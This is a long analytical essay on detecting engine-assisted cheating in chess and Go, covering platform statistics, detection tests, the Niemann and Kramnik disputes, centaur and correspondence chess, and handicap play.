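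In January 2026, Chess.com users filed more than 1.2 million reports, and the site closed 152,000 accounts for fair play violations, 11 of them belonging to titled players, according to its *Fair Play Update* (2026) for that month. The accounts closed for cheating made up 0.52% of active users, or about one in 190. The *Fair Play Update* (2026) for March gives 130,000 closures, 18 of them of titled players. The January share is well below Regan's estimate of nearly one in 50 online, but it counts only the players whom the site caught in a single month.

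Automatic rules must make most of these decisions. *Breaking Down 100,000 Closures a Month*, a post by Chess.com's fair play team, gives the team's size as 30. January's closures would then come to about 5,000 per person, or one every two minutes of working time. The site added more rules for automatic bans in October 2025, according to that month's *Fair Play Update*, and it has a separate review process for titled players. A user's report almost always triggers an automatic check of the opponent's games.

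The post also lists account age among the factors that stand out most in closed accounts. Considering age amounts to using different base rates for new and old accounts, so the same suspicious game counts more against an account opened yesterday than against one with ten years of ordinary play. Honest newcomers therefore run a higher risk of a false alarm.

All these figures come from the platforms themselves. The number of closed accounts doesn't show how many of the players were innocent, and the sites have good reason to hide the details of their methods from cheats. Outsiders therefore can't check the error rate the way they could, in principle, with a published formula.

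### Differences in Go

Regan and Haworth's model needs only the values of the available moves and the move the player chose, so in principle it also works for Go. Getting those values is harder in Go, because a player still has more than 200 moves to choose from after 150 moves, and engines such as KataGo search very few of them. To get a value for every legal move, an analyst would have to search the position after each one separately.

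The unit used to measure errors also matters. When KataGo gives one side a 99% chance of winning, a move that loses five points of territory may reduce that chance by less than one percentage point, so an analyst who measures errors by winning chances will hardly notice it. Counting points avoids this, but an engine trained only on results, as AlphaGo was, may give up points for safety when it is ahead, so a cheat who copies its moves may look inaccurate.

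Excluding the first few moves removes memorised play less cleanly in Go than in chess, because Go players can use a learned corner sequence at almost any time in the opening. Cerioli and colleagues found that honest professionals make far more errors late in a game than in the opening, so a fair test would have to compare late moves with other late moves.

Go programs can also learn move probabilities directly from human games instead of deriving them from values. AlphaGo's odds for move 37 came from this method. Such probabilities need the same caution as a high z-score, since Lee Sedol found his equally improbable move 78 without an engine.

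## How much engine help escapes detection

A test based on moves adds up small signs of engine use over many positions, so players who get help only a few times per game are the hardest to catch. How much this matters depends on how much a few engine moves improve a player's results and how few a test can detect. Researchers published estimates of both in 2026, using simulations because real cheats rarely admit which moves they looked up.

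### What a few engine moves are worth

In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) had two copies of Stockfish, both weakened to a rating of 1500, play each other. A third copy at full strength could replace White's move up to a fixed number of times per game. Without help, White scored an average of 0.515 points per game, slightly more than half because White moves first.

Keren tried three ways of choosing when to help. The simplest is to help on randomly chosen moves. Under the threshold rule, the helper estimates how much its own move would raise White's expected score over the move White would probably play, and helps if the difference is large enough. Under the look-ahead rule, the helper also predicts how much it could gain by waiting, and helps only if helping now is worth at least about as much. Each score in the table is an average over a million games. The last column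 converts the best score in each row to rating points with the Elo formula and subtracts White's usual advantage.

| Assisted moves allowed | Random | Threshold | Look-ahead | Best result as a rating gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.656 | 0.705 | about 140 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.762 | 0.822 | about 255 |
| 3 | 0.553 | 0.838 | – | about 275 |
| 4 | 0.570 | 0.907 | – | about 385 |

One engine move at a random moment has no measurable effect on the score, and five random moves raise it only to 0.585. Most of the time, the weaker player's own move is probably nearly as good, or the engine's move needs a follow-up that the weaker player won't find. Nearly all the benefit comes from the few moments when the player is about to make a mistake. When the helper was allowed three interventions, it used all three in only 44% of games.

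Humans would gain less than the weakened engine, because they are worse at winning good positions. Keren compared the engine with Lichess players rated 1500 to 1520. From positions at move 30 in which White's expected score was 0.75, the engine scored 0.81 and the humans 0.64. The average difference over ten such comparisons was 0.08, so he lowers the score with one assisted move from 0.71 to 0.63, which is still worth about 85 rating points. The same deduction would leave 0.74 for two assisted moves, which is probably too high because the humans fell further behind the engine in better positions. Subtracting 0.17, the largest difference Keren found, would leave 0.65.

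These figures are for 1500-level play, and it isn't clear how they change for stronger players. A grandmaster makes smaller mistakes, so a single engine move should correct less. But grandmasters are also much better at turning a small advantage into a win. Keren's helper could also predict White's unaided moves unrealistically well, since it could run the same weakened engine.

### Gathering evidence game after game

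Officials usually calculate a z-score for a fixed set of games. If they recalculate it after every round and act the first time it exceeds the threshold, an honest player's score has many chances to exceed it by luck. *Chess Signatures of Play* (Turk and Polson, 2026) proposes a test that officials could run after every game without this problem.

The test needs a large collection of the player's honest games. For each new game, it calculates p, the probability that an honest game by this player would look at least as unusual. It then turns p into a factor:

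f(p) = (1 − p + p · ln p) / (p · (ln p)²)

The test starts with a value of 1 and multiplies it by each game's factor. An ordinary game with p = 0.5 gives a factor of 0.64, and a surprising one with p = 0.01 gives 4.45. If the value ever reaches 100, the test flags the player.

Turk and Polson compare this to a gambler who bets against the player's honesty and stakes the whole fortune on every game. When the player is honest, p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the factor averages no more than 1. A gambler who starts with 1 therefore can't end with more than 1 on average, whenever they decide to stop. If the fortune reached 100 for more than 1% of honest players, a gambler who always stopped there would break that limit. So the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts.

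In one simulated match with heavy engine help, the value passed 100 in the tenth game. Two games with p of about 0.001 had each multiplied it by almost 18, while most of the others had slightly reduced it. With the 800 honest games that Turk and Polson used for comparison, a single game can multiply the value by at most about 18, so one game is never enough to flag a player.

To decide how unusual a game is, the test looks at the order of good moves and difficult positions. Let c be the complexity of the position before each move and q the quality of the move played. The main measure is

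A = ½ × the sum over all moves t of (cₜ₋₁qₜ − cₜqₜ₋₁)

If complexity over three moves is 0, 1, 0 and quality is 0, 0, 1, the good move comes just after the difficult position and A is ½. If quality is instead 1, 0, 0, the good move comes just before it and A is −½. Honest players should have an average A close to zero, because their mistakes come in the difficult positions themselves. Turk and Polson assume that a cheat's good moves tend to come one move after a difficult position, which makes A positive.

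In one simulation, players took engine help on a fixed number of their 40 moves per game, and a detection test monitored each player for 40 games. The test had essentially no power to detect help on 5 or fewer moves per game. It caught 15% of the cheats who took help on 8 moves, 79% of those who took it on 12, and all of those who took it on 20. It raised no false alarms in a separate set of 400 simulated matches by honest players.

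The assumed delay of one move is questionable. A player who looks up a difficult position would normally play the engine's move in that position, not one move later. In the small example, the qualities would then be 0, 1, 0, and A would be zero. The test also includes five related measures. One that tracks agreement with the engine might detect such help, but these five added almost nothing in the simulation. The test's power against real cheats could therefore be quite different.

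A false alarm rate of 1% is also far too high for punishing anyone, because by Regan's estimate far fewer than 1% of players cheat in person. Officials could set a stricter threshold, but the test would then need more games, roughly ln(1/a)/g, where a is the false alarm rate and g is the average growth per game in the logarithm of the running value. In Turk and Polson's most heavily assisted case g is 0.313, so a rate of 1% requires about 15 games. (The median in their simulation was 14.) Matching FIDE's threshold for in-person games, one in 3.5 million, would take about 48. With very light help g is negative, so further games weaken the evidence.

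### Whether undetected help still pays

Keren's cheats took help on one to four moves per game, which is within the range that Turk and Polson's test can't detect. Even with Keren's deduction for human play, one well-timed move per game would gain a player about five extra points over 40 games. Luck gives a 40-game score a standard deviation of about three points, so five extra points wouldn't be unusual enough on their own to reveal the cheating.

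However, the test that missed these cheats is designed to find patterns in the order of moves, and a simple count of engine matches may do better. Suppose a player has a 50% chance of matching the engine on each of 40 moves per game, and help replaces two moves per game that would not have matched. In a nine-game tournament, this adds 18 matches to an expected 180. The standard deviation is 9.5, so the z-score is 1.9, too low even to support other evidence under FIDE's rules. Over 40 games, it adds 80 matches to an expected 800, and the z-score is 4.0, just below the threshold for online games. So help on two moves per game could decide a tournament without attracting attention, but the same habit becomes visible if officials combine a year or more of games. This is a best case for the officials, because a cheat's rating rises with the results, which raises the expected number of matches.

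Turk and Polson's own comparison also supports using both kinds of test. They measured how often each test ranked a randomly chosen assisted game as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing would score 50%. When a simulated player took a little help on every move, a test based on totals scored 100% and the order-based test 59%. When the totals stayed normal and only the timing of the good moves was suspicious, the totals test scored 49% and the order-based test 95%. A combined test scored 99% in the first case and 94% in the second.

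### Honest players who look suspicious

Officials could catch lighter cheating by lowering their thresholds, but they would then accuse more honest players. In *On the Limits of Engine Analysis for Cheating Detection in Chess* (2015), the computer scientists David Barnes and Julio Hernandez-Castro analysed a large collection of games in which they were confident that nobody had cheated. They found many that an analyst could easily mistake for engine-assisted play, and concluded that the moves of a single game are not safe evidence of cheating. They also found that the measured agreement between a player's moves and an engine's can change when the same game is analysed twice with the same settings.

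Long winning streaks can mislead people in the same way. In November 2023 Kramnik publicly suggested that Hikaru Nakamura's score of 45.5 out of 46 in online blitz (games lasting a few minutes) was too improbable to be honest. Suppose a player wins 90% of games against the opponents they usually meet. The chance of winning 46 particular games in a row is about 0.8%. But 5,000 games contain 108 separate stretches of 46, and the player has about a 57% chance of winning every game in at least one of them. Someone who searches a busy player's record for an impressive streak will therefore usually find one.

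According to Turk and Polson, Chess.com had produced nearly 2,000 reports on Nakamura's games and found no cheating. They also cite an analysis, which Polson co-wrote, that put the probability of Nakamura's innocence at about 99.6%. Their own test raised no alarm in 400 simulated runs of 46 games by a player with similar accuracy, but this is weak evidence about Nakamura because they had programmed the simulated player to be honest.

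They also warn that a player their test doesn't flag could still be cheating, because the test has almost no power to detect light help.

### The Niemann dispute

In September 2022 Hans Niemann, a 19-year-old American grandmaster, beat Magnus Carlsen in the Sinquefield Cup, an elite tournament in St. Louis. Carlsen withdrew the next day. Later that month he resigned an online game against Niemann after one move and said he believed Niemann had cheated more, and more recently, than he had admitted. Niemann had admitted to cheating online at ages 12 and 16 but denied ever cheating over the board.

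Carlsen cited Niemann's unusual progress and his own impression that Niemann hadn't been tense or fully concentrating during their game, but he gave no statistical proof. In October 2022 Chess.com published a report that used statistics and concluded that Niemann had probably cheated in more than 100 online games. It called his rise over the board extraordinary and listed some events for further examination, but it did not conclude that he had cheated in person. Regan analysed Niemann's recent games over the board and found no evidence of cheating.

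The two sets of statistics are compatible because they concern different games. A player with a record of cheating online is more likely to cheat in person than a player about whom nothing is known, so the record justifies closer checks. But it doesn't prove that Niemann had help in St. Louis, and a normal z-score doesn't rule it out, since one or two assisted moves would hardly affect the score.

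Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com and others for at least $100 million. A federal judge dismissed the case in June 2023, and the parties settled in August. Chess.com let Niemann return and stood by its report, while Carlsen acknowledged that there was no determinative evidence that Niemann had cheated in their game. That December, FIDE's ethics commission cleared Carlsen of making a reckless accusation but fined him €10,000 for withdrawing from the tournament.

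### The case against Kramnik

From September 2023 to October 2025, Kramnik posted statistics about named players on social media, often with remarks such as "Enjoy", and called Chess.com's weekly event "Cheating Tuesdays". The FIDE Ethics & Disciplinary Commission's *Case no. 12/2025* (2026) sets out the arguments on both sides of his dispute with other players.

FIDE's Fair Play Commission, which brought one of the two complaints, asked several experts to examine Kramnik's claims. David Smerdon, a grandmaster and economist, applied Kramnik's parameters to the top 50 blitz players on Chess.com and found that their streaks were normal. Regan found no evidence of cheating in the Titled Tuesday games of Nakamura or of Daniel Naroditsky, an American grandmaster whom Kramnik had repeatedly targeted. The experts also objected to using accuracy scores and performance ratings as proof of misconduct.

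Kramnik replied that he had never accused anyone. He said he had published correct figures that called for an investigation, and that FIDE and Chess.com had ignored his offers to cooperate. He argued that the experts had tested the wrong thing, because he looks for streaks in which a player does better than expected, not just winning streaks. He also accused the experts of bias. He did not answer the investigators' questions, because he disputed their authority to ask them.

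The ethics commission's three members declined to rule that Kramnik's method was unreliable. He had never fully disclosed it, so the experts had worked from fragments. A majority still found him guilty of reckless or manifestly unfounded accusations. They held that repeatedly linking named players to suspicious results can amount to an accusation even if nobody writes that the players cheated, and that an unvalidated method is not sufficient grounds for one. Even if his figures had justified a private inquiry, he should have used FIDE's confidential reporting procedure.

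The chairman, Khaled Arfa, disagreed with this part of the decision. He argued that merely publishing statistics is not an accusation, and compared the case with an earlier one, evidently Carlsen's, in which a player had withdrawn from a tournament without explicitly accusing anyone. He thought it wrong to dismiss Kramnik's method as unverified, since the experts could not refute it. He also pointed out that other leading players had voiced suspicions.

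Arfa is right that the experts did not refute the method, but that doesn't mean the method supports an accusation. Until someone tests it on players known to be honest, nobody knows how many of them it would mark as suspicious, and the chance that a marked player is guilty depends on that number. An undisclosed method would also be harder to refute than a published one, so Arfa's argument gives an accuser a reason to keep the method secret.

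All three members found Kramnik guilty of cyberbullying and of failing to act as a role model. They noted that nobody responsible for the established detection systems uses them to publish data about named players. The complaints described serious harm. The Czech grandmaster David Navara reported panic attacks and suicidal thoughts. Kramnik denied having accused him of cheating. Friends of Naroditsky, who died in October 2025 at 29, said the allegations had distressed him. The Fair Play Commission did not claim that the allegations caused his death, and Kramnik denied any link.

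The Fair Play Commission had asked for a four-year ban and a fine of €25,000. The ethics commission imposed the two-year ban, but the second year takes effect only if Kramnik commits another offence within a three-year probation period. It also ordered 12 months of unpaid service to the chess community. It imposed no fine because it read the rules as forbidding a ban and a fine for the same offence. It dismissed three charges, including one of causing reputational harm.

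Kramnik appealed within a week, alleging repeated procedural violations, according to Aleshin's *Крамник обжаловал дисквалификацию ФИДЕ* (2026). He also took the case to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which scheduled a hearing for 4 December 2026, as RIA Novosti's *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE* (2026) reports. Separately, he is suing FIDE in Lausanne for about $675,000 in damages.

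### Evidence from outside the moves

A phone found in a player's pocket is equally strong evidence whether the player used it for one move or for thirty. Physical checks are therefore most useful against players who get help on only a few moves, where statistical evidence is weakest. Organisers ban phones from the playing area, scan players with metal detectors and watch the toilets. Some also delay the live broadcast of the moves, so that an accomplice elsewhere sees each position too late to help. The organisers in St. Louis introduced a 15-minute delay after Carlsen withdrew.

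The best-known convictions of grandmasters for cheating in person rest on this kind of evidence. Igors Rausis received a six-year ban after a photograph showed him with a phone in a toilet during a tournament in 2019. Officials suspected Kirill Shevchenko after a phone turned up in a toilet at the Spanish team championship in October 2024. FIDE's appeal chamber later unanimously confirmed his guilt and banned him for three years, with one year suspended. He therefore had to sit out two years, a year longer than Kramnik did for his public statements.

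Online organisers can't search a player's room in the same way, so they rely on cameras and on monitoring software such as Proctor. They also have to make sure the account's owner is the person playing, because a stronger friend who takes over for a few games may leave no sign of engine use.

Turk and Polson propose a check for this that uses the moves themselves. It compares a recent block of a player's games with an older block. For every pair of games, a formula gives a number for how similar they are in the way accuracy, complexity and engine matches develop. The difference between the blocks is then

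D = (average similarity within the old block) + (average similarity within the recent block) − 2 × (average similarity between the blocks)

If one person played all the games in the same style, D should be close to zero. To find out whether a larger value could be due to chance, the analyst shuffles the games between the two blocks many times and recalculates D each time. If the real value is higher than 99% of the shuffled ones, the style has probably changed.

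Turk and Polson did not try this check on real players. Related work suggests that it could succeed. Keren notes that researchers have built models of individual chess players that capture stable personal habits. But a player's style can change for many innocent reasons, such as a new opening, a faster time limit or a few months of good coaching. The check would also miss a player who had help in the older games used for comparison. An organiser could use it to decide whose identity to verify on camera, but it would not be enough evidence to ban anyone.

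## Whether a human still adds anything to an engine

A player who secretly uses an engine plays better, but it is much less obvious that the player adds anything to the engine's play. A centaur is a human and an engine playing as one team, with the human making the final choice. The team shows complementarity if it does better than its best member alone. The engine is now always the best member, so the test is to compare the same engine with and without the human, on the same hardware and for the same length of time.

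Other comparisons can't replace this one. If a centaur beats a grandmaster, the engine alone would probably have won too. If it beats another centaur, it may have the better human or just the faster computer, and both teams might still lose to an engine playing alone. A win against an older engine may only show how much engines have improved.

The human also has to make up for their own errors. Suppose each good decision raises the team's expected score by 0.02 points and a mistyped move lowers it by half a point. One typing error then cancels out 25 good decisions.

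### From Advanced Chess to freestyle

In June 1998 Kasparov played a match against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in which both could consult a computer during the games. He called this Advanced Chess. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers, but the match in León ended 3–3. The computers probably cancelled much of Kasparov's advantage in calculation, although six games is a small sample. Neither man played against an unaided engine, so the match couldn't test whether a human with an engine plays better than the engine alone.

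Freestyle tournaments came closer, because engines playing alone could enter. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi and the German magazine Computer-Schach und Spiele held eight of them online from 2005 to 2008. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that about 50 teams played in the qualifier for the first. Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players with computers. ChessBase concluded that the most powerful chess player on the planet was a grandmaster with a computer.

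Four days later, two amateurs won the tournament and its $10,000 first prize. Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who played as ZackS, had US ratings of 1685 and 1381. Spectators had assumed that a grandmaster, rumoured to be Kasparov, was helping them. In ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), Cramton and Stephen describe working with three ordinary computers, mostly running the engines Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. They usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, from their own experience or because the engines agreed on them. Each man then analysed different lines, and when one found a strong line, they compared the engines' evaluations of it.

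They had also prepared their openings thoroughly. In the final they drew two games with the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov and then won the third, in an opening that Stephen had tested in hundreds of engine games. Their preparation lasted until move 18, when they had more time on the clock than at the start. On move 23 they rejected the move that almost every engine preferred, because they thought a different queen move would make Dobrov's only sensible plan harder. A draw in the fourth game gave them the match.

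Kasparov's well-known conclusion from this, in a 2010 essay in The New York Review of Books, was that a weak human with a machine and a better process had proved superior to a strong computer alone, and even to a strong human with a machine and an inferior process. The tournament supports the comparison between the two humans fairly well. ZackS finished a full point ahead of the field in both the qualifier and the main event, then beat titled players in the knockout rounds, so a high rating clearly wasn't what a team needed most.

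There is less evidence about computers playing alone. Two versions of Hydra, a chess machine with special-purpose hardware, failed to reach the quarter-finals, and the larger one had some human help. The only unaided engine in the quarter-finals was Dieb Fritz, which ran on a powerful server and lost to the grandmaster Vladimir Kosyrev. Because Kosyrev had a weaker computer, his win is better evidence than ZackS's victory that a human adds something to an engine, but it was one short match. Ten months later a team using Hydra won the second tournament, according to ChessBase's *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament* (2006), so a single event is a poor guide to which kind of team was stronger.

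Nobody entered Shredder 8 alone on ZackS's three computers with the same opening preparation. The amateurs' process probably improved on the engines of 2005, but a program could have done some of it, such as comparing two engines and searching longer when they disagreed.

### Regan's comparison of centaurs and engines

Regan and colleagues tried to answer the question by estimating a rating from the quality of the moves in each of three sets of games, using the model Regan had developed for cheating cases. The sets were 129 games from the finals of three freestyle tournaments in 2007 and 2008, 84 games that seven of the strongest engines of the time had played against each other, and 90 games from a 2013 tournament between engines. The ranges in the table are two standard deviations either way.

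| Games | All moves from move 9 | Moves 9 to 60 only |
|---|---|---|
| Freestyle finals, 2007–08 | 3106 (3078–3133) | 3112 (3084–3141) |
| Engines alone, 2007–08 | 2985 (2954–3016) | 3056 (3023–3088) |
| Engines alone, 2013 | 3083 (3062–3105) | 3096 (3072–3120) |

Excluding moves after move 60, the centaurs' estimated rating was 56 points higher than that of the engines of their day, for an expected score of 58%. This gap is about 2.6 standard deviations, so it is probably not luck. With all moves included, the gap is 121 points, for an expected score of 67%, but engines played much longer games, and their late moves lowered their estimated rating. By 2013 engines alone had almost caught up with the centaurs of five years earlier.

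The two sides had unequal resources. The engines ran on standard computers with four processor cores, while the teams used whatever computers they owned and often several programs. The engines had more time on the clock. The teams also benefited from preparation. The count starts at move 9, so a team that had worked out its first 17 moves at home would get credit for nine of them as if it had found them during the game.

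The estimates also depend on the same shallow Rybka 3 search that Regan had used in 2011, which was about 400 points weaker than the play it was grading. A centaur would score lower for good moves that this search missed. But many of the teams had used earlier versions of Rybka, so their moves may have scored unusually well.

Regan's 2010 study of freestyle games also used Rybka 3, so it had the same possible bias. In 2013 he redid it with Stockfish 4, which didn't exist when the teams played. The new version, *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, compares 850 freestyle performances with 849 by engines from the same years. Stockfish spent at most about 20 seconds on most moves, far less than the players had. Regan argues that it can still measure overall quality, just as you can use a net to compare the density of particles in two bodies of water even if most particles slip through.

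When Regan ranked all the performances by how often the moves matched Stockfish's choice, freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places, but when he ranked them by average error, the teams took slightly fewer than half of the top places. The matching result is less convincing because the teams' games contain more forcing positions, where anyone matches an engine more often. Average error is less sensitive to this, and by that measure the teams had no advantage over engines.

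### The Freestyle Battle of 2014

After 2008 there was no freestyle tournament of comparable strength until February 2014, when 30 invited players began a two-month event with $20,000 in prizes. Nickel (2014), who directed the tournament, describes it in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*. Before every round, participants could choose to play as a centaur or let an engine play alone.

After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs led engines by 53.5 to 42.5, with 24 wins, 59 draws and 13 losses. They had White in 54 of the 96 games. Weighting both colours equally lowers their score from 55.7% to 54.4%, a lead of about 30 rating points. Chance alone would produce a gap this large, in either direction, about one time in eight.

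Hardware was unequal here too. Against Cryptic, a private engine on very fast computers, the centaurs scored 15 out of 30. Their whole lead came from games against the other engines, so it may partly reflect better hardware. In a preliminary analysis of the tournament's moves, Regan and colleagues found no clear gain in quality over the best engines playing alone. So humans probably did add something in freestyle chess in 2007 and 2008, but by 2014 their contribution had become too small to measure reliably.

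In one game from round 9, a human could have improved on the engines' choice but missed the chance. Erdogan Günes, playing Black, exchanged queens because several engines scored the alternative, a queen check, as no better than a draw. The check would have won through a rook sacrifice whose benefit appears about ten moves later. Stockfish needed three minutes to find it on an ordinary computer, and Houdini needed 80 minutes to show even a slight advantage. Günes would have gained half a point by having the engine analyse the check for longer. His opponent, while waiting, noticed Komodo examining the move, but Günes trusted the draw score.

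Nickel lists other ways a person can help, such as comparing engines, managing time and choosing between moves that an engine scores equally. But operating the software takes time, and an engine playing alone can calculate without interruption while its opponent thinks. People also make mistakes. According to *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, mistyped moves spoiled several games in the tournament, and one player under time pressure resigned in a position that was only slightly worse because he assumed he had blundered.

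Even so, some people kept winning. Anson Williams of England won two freestyle tournaments in 2007 and then the 2014 event (The Week in Chess, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*, 2014). Luck is an unlikely explanation for all three wins, but his resources may have helped. He brought two quad-core computers from London to the second tournament, where the players competed in one room (ChessBase, *Chess Festival in Benidorm*). By 2014 he had a team of four that included a specialist in opening books and databases, while the runner-up, Alvin Alcala of the Philippines, competed alone (Ang, *Portrait of Alvin Alcala*, 2014). Differences between centaur teams clearly mattered, but they don't show that any team was better than an engine.

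Matches against a stronger engine are no more informative. In July 2014 the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, playing with the older engine Rybka 3, lost the first game of a match against Stockfish 5. He annotated the game in *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?*. He couldn't make up the difference between the two engines in that game, but the result doesn't show whether he improved Rybka's play.

### Correspondence chess

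Centaurs still compete in correspondence chess, where the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines. Players send their moves over the internet and can think about each one for days or weeks. A human's slowness therefore hardly matters, so if people can still improve on an engine anywhere, it should be here.

Hardly anyone wins a game of top-level correspondence chess any more. In the 1960s, before useful engines existed, Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses. Jon Edwards won the 32nd, which ran from 2020 to 2022, with two wins and 14 draws. One of the two opponents he beat apparently entered the wrong move by mistake, and the other seems to have forfeited nearly all his games, according to The Spectator Australia's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022). The column found only one ordinary win in the other 120 games.

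The 33rd final had none at all. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, records 126 draws and ten wins, and all ten wins resulted from the sudden death of Aleksandr Dronov, a former champion. The ten players who had been awarded those wins shared the title. The 34th final began in December 2024 with 15 players, who will play 105 games. By 23 August 2026, 54% of the games had finished, all of them drawn, as Tani (2026), in his next *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, writes. (Quiet draws tend to finish early, so a few wins may still come.)

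Lower-level events are similar. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, says around 98% of games in many tournaments are drawn. The American player Rhine drew all 12 of his games in a 2023 national championship event and tied for second place, because the tournament had only one decisive game.

### The case that people still help

Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, believes that until recently he could add a great deal to an engine, and gives two examples from before the current generation of engines. In the first, a well-known opening book recommended castling on move 21. Engines of the time rated the resulting endgame as good for White because of an extra pawn, but Black could hold it by blocking the dark squares. Edwards looked for an endgame in which the rooks stayed on the board, found a rook move that led to one, and won on move 77.

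Edwards's second example is a 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion. On move 12 Edwards made a bishop move that appears to lose a piece. The move looks bad in a short search, but several moves later White has a winning bishop sacrifice. Edwards says the idea came from a human and was confirmed by computer. A month after the game ended, the former world champion Viswanathan Anand reached the same position and chose a different move.

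Such help could work because an engine drops most moves early, and a human can make it examine one of them as if it were the main line. If the move looks bad for the first few half-moves but good afterwards, this can save hours of searching elsewhere. A human can also recognise that an extra pawn is useless in a certain endgame, as with the fortresses that engines misjudge, and look for a different endgame.

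Wolff Morrow, then one of the ten highest-rated American correspondence players, described his method in an interview in *Talking modern correspondence chess* (Nastasio, 2018). He sorted the candidate moves by piece, used the engine to analyse ideas that neither he nor the engine had examined, and kept notes on the results. Before a game he looked through the opponent's past games for lines that nobody had tested properly. He thought that a player who simply copied a powerful engine could reach a decent rating but not the top. He was still using a computer from 2008, which is some evidence that hardware alone didn't decide results.

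Edwards thinks neural engines have since removed most of these opportunities. He sees long manoeuvres behind fixed pawns as the main remaining hope, and he tried this against Sergey Osipov in the 32nd final. He planned to force Black to advance a pawn, one square at a time, until White could break through on the other side of the board. Forcing the pawn to its third rank from home took about 40 moves, and the next step would have taken longer than the fifty-move rule allows. Edwards had to change plans, and the game was drawn on move 119.

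An engine searching move by move may well never have found that plan. But the plan didn't win a point, and nobody can tell from the game whether an engine playing alone would have done worse.

### The case for computing power and patience

Edwards's earlier wins don't settle the question either. His opponents also had engines and could choose how to use them, so the games show that he did better research than they did. An engine that spent as many hours on the same positions might have found both moves. The Spectator Australia reports that Edwards spent thousands of hours trying to win a single game in the 32nd final.

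Much of the research that used to distinguish one player from another is now available to everyone. Edwards himself lists databases of other users' engine analysis, including one that evaluates practically every opening move. A player who once gained an advantage by directing an engine to neglected lines may now find that other people's computers have already examined them.

Some readers of Morrow's interview doubted that chess skill had anything to do with his success. One attributed it to patient, brute-force checking of many computer lines. Another called chess ability largely irrelevant for centaurs and cited Williams, whom he described as a player of about 1600. ZackS's ratings are consistent with this view. But someone who plays chess badly may still be good at deciding which lines deserve another night of analysis. If so, the human does add something, although a well-written program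 might do the same job.

Strong centaurs have also been wrong about how long they would stay ahead. Morrow expected AlphaZero to fail in an ordinary engine tournament and thought engines of its type couldn't catch up with the knowledge stored in correspondence databases. Five years later, Edwards listed Leela, which learns the way AlphaZero did, among the engines that had transformed his game.

### Why draws hide any difference in skill

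Most experts believe chess is a draw with perfect play. If so, two teams that make no losing mistakes will always draw with each other, and their results can't show whether one understands the game better.

Even if one player is better, the difference takes many games to show. Suppose 98% of games are draws and the better player wins 1.5% and loses 0.5%. This player wins three times as often as they lose, but their expected score is only 0.505 per game, equivalent to a rating gap of less than four points. The standard deviation for a single game is about 0.07, so the advantage takes about 800 games to reach two standard errors. A player in a 17-player world championship final plays 16 games, and would average one decisive game every three finals.

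The draws therefore don't show whether human direction adds nothing to a modern engine or improves the analysis in ways that no longer affect results in ordinary chess. Decisive games alone would not show this either, because correspondence events have no official entry by an engine playing by itself. Some players may simply copy their engine's moves, but nobody knows which players do.

Organisers have begun looking for ways to produce more decisive results. In November 2025 Nickel started a 78-game tournament that scores draws on a finer scale, giving more of the points to the player with more material at the end. One reader objected that the player with less material is often the one with winning chances, so the scale would reward something other than good chess.

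Others leave the scoring alone and change the starting position. In the ICCF's *Unbalanced Openings Test Tournament 1 Section B* (2025), seven players rated 2500 or higher play 42 games from openings that favour one side. The idea comes from the Top Chess Engine Championship, a contest between engines that had the same problem with draws. One participant, Harvey Williamson, wrote in *ICCF tries to value draws*, a thread Uski opened on the TalkChess forum in 2025, that he expected 99% of the games to be decisive.

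If the favoured side nearly always won, the new format would hide differences in skill as thoroughly as the old one, because two players would each win with the favoured side and lose with the other, whether or not they were equally strong. Skill affects the result most when the result is in doubt, so the best openings are those in which equal players win about half their games with the favoured side and draw the rest.

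Another proposal is to forbid Black to castle on the kingside and give Black the full point for a draw. In *The 100 pct draw problem in ICCF (top) correspondence chess*, a TalkChess thread Kaan began in 2022, the correspondence grandmaster Nigel Robson reported that relative strength seemed to affect the results in a trial of these rules, though he had played only a few games by then. Larry Kaufman, a developer of Komodo, thought White had a small advantage and suggested also forbidding White to castle on the queenside. With that change, Stockfish gave White a 50% chance of winning.

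### An experiment that could settle it

A proper test would use openings balanced in this way and have a centaur play the same engine without a human. Both sides would get identical computers and the same total computing time, and they would play each opening twice, swapping colors. The engine's side would also need the same chance to prepare openings in advance. Otherwise, the test would mostly measure the value of an opening book.

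Every game has a winner under Robson's scoring, so the standard deviation for one game is close to 0.5. If a human added 50 rating points, the centaur would score about 57%, and about 200 games would be enough to put that score two standard errors above 50%. A gain of 20 points would need about 1,200 games. Playing that many games at correspondence speed would take one player years, but it is feasible for a federation, since over 200 people entered the ICCF's 2026 preliminaries alone.

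The experiment should include a third competitor, a program that follows the centaurs' methods by itself. This program would compare several engines, force each to examine moves it had dropped, and give more time to positions where they disagree. If centaurs beat the plain engine but not this program, their advantage is a better way of using engines, which no longer requires a human. If they beat both, the organisers could look at the moves where the human overruled the engine to see what the program had missed. Nobody appears to have run this experiment with current engines.

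## How large a head start the best humans need

Unequal starting positions can also make games between an engine and an unaided human worth playing. In chess the engine gives odds, meaning it starts without a pawn or a piece. In Go the weaker player takes Black and puts extra stones on the board before White's first move. If each side then wins about half the games, the head start, or handicap, measures the gap in strength between them.

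### Handicap as a measure

Handicap games can compare humans and engines that don't share a rating pool, whichever side is stronger. Before AlphaGo, Go programs needed the handicap. According to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, Zen and Crazy Stone beat professionals of the highest rank with four or five extra stones. Now engines give stones to the world's best player.

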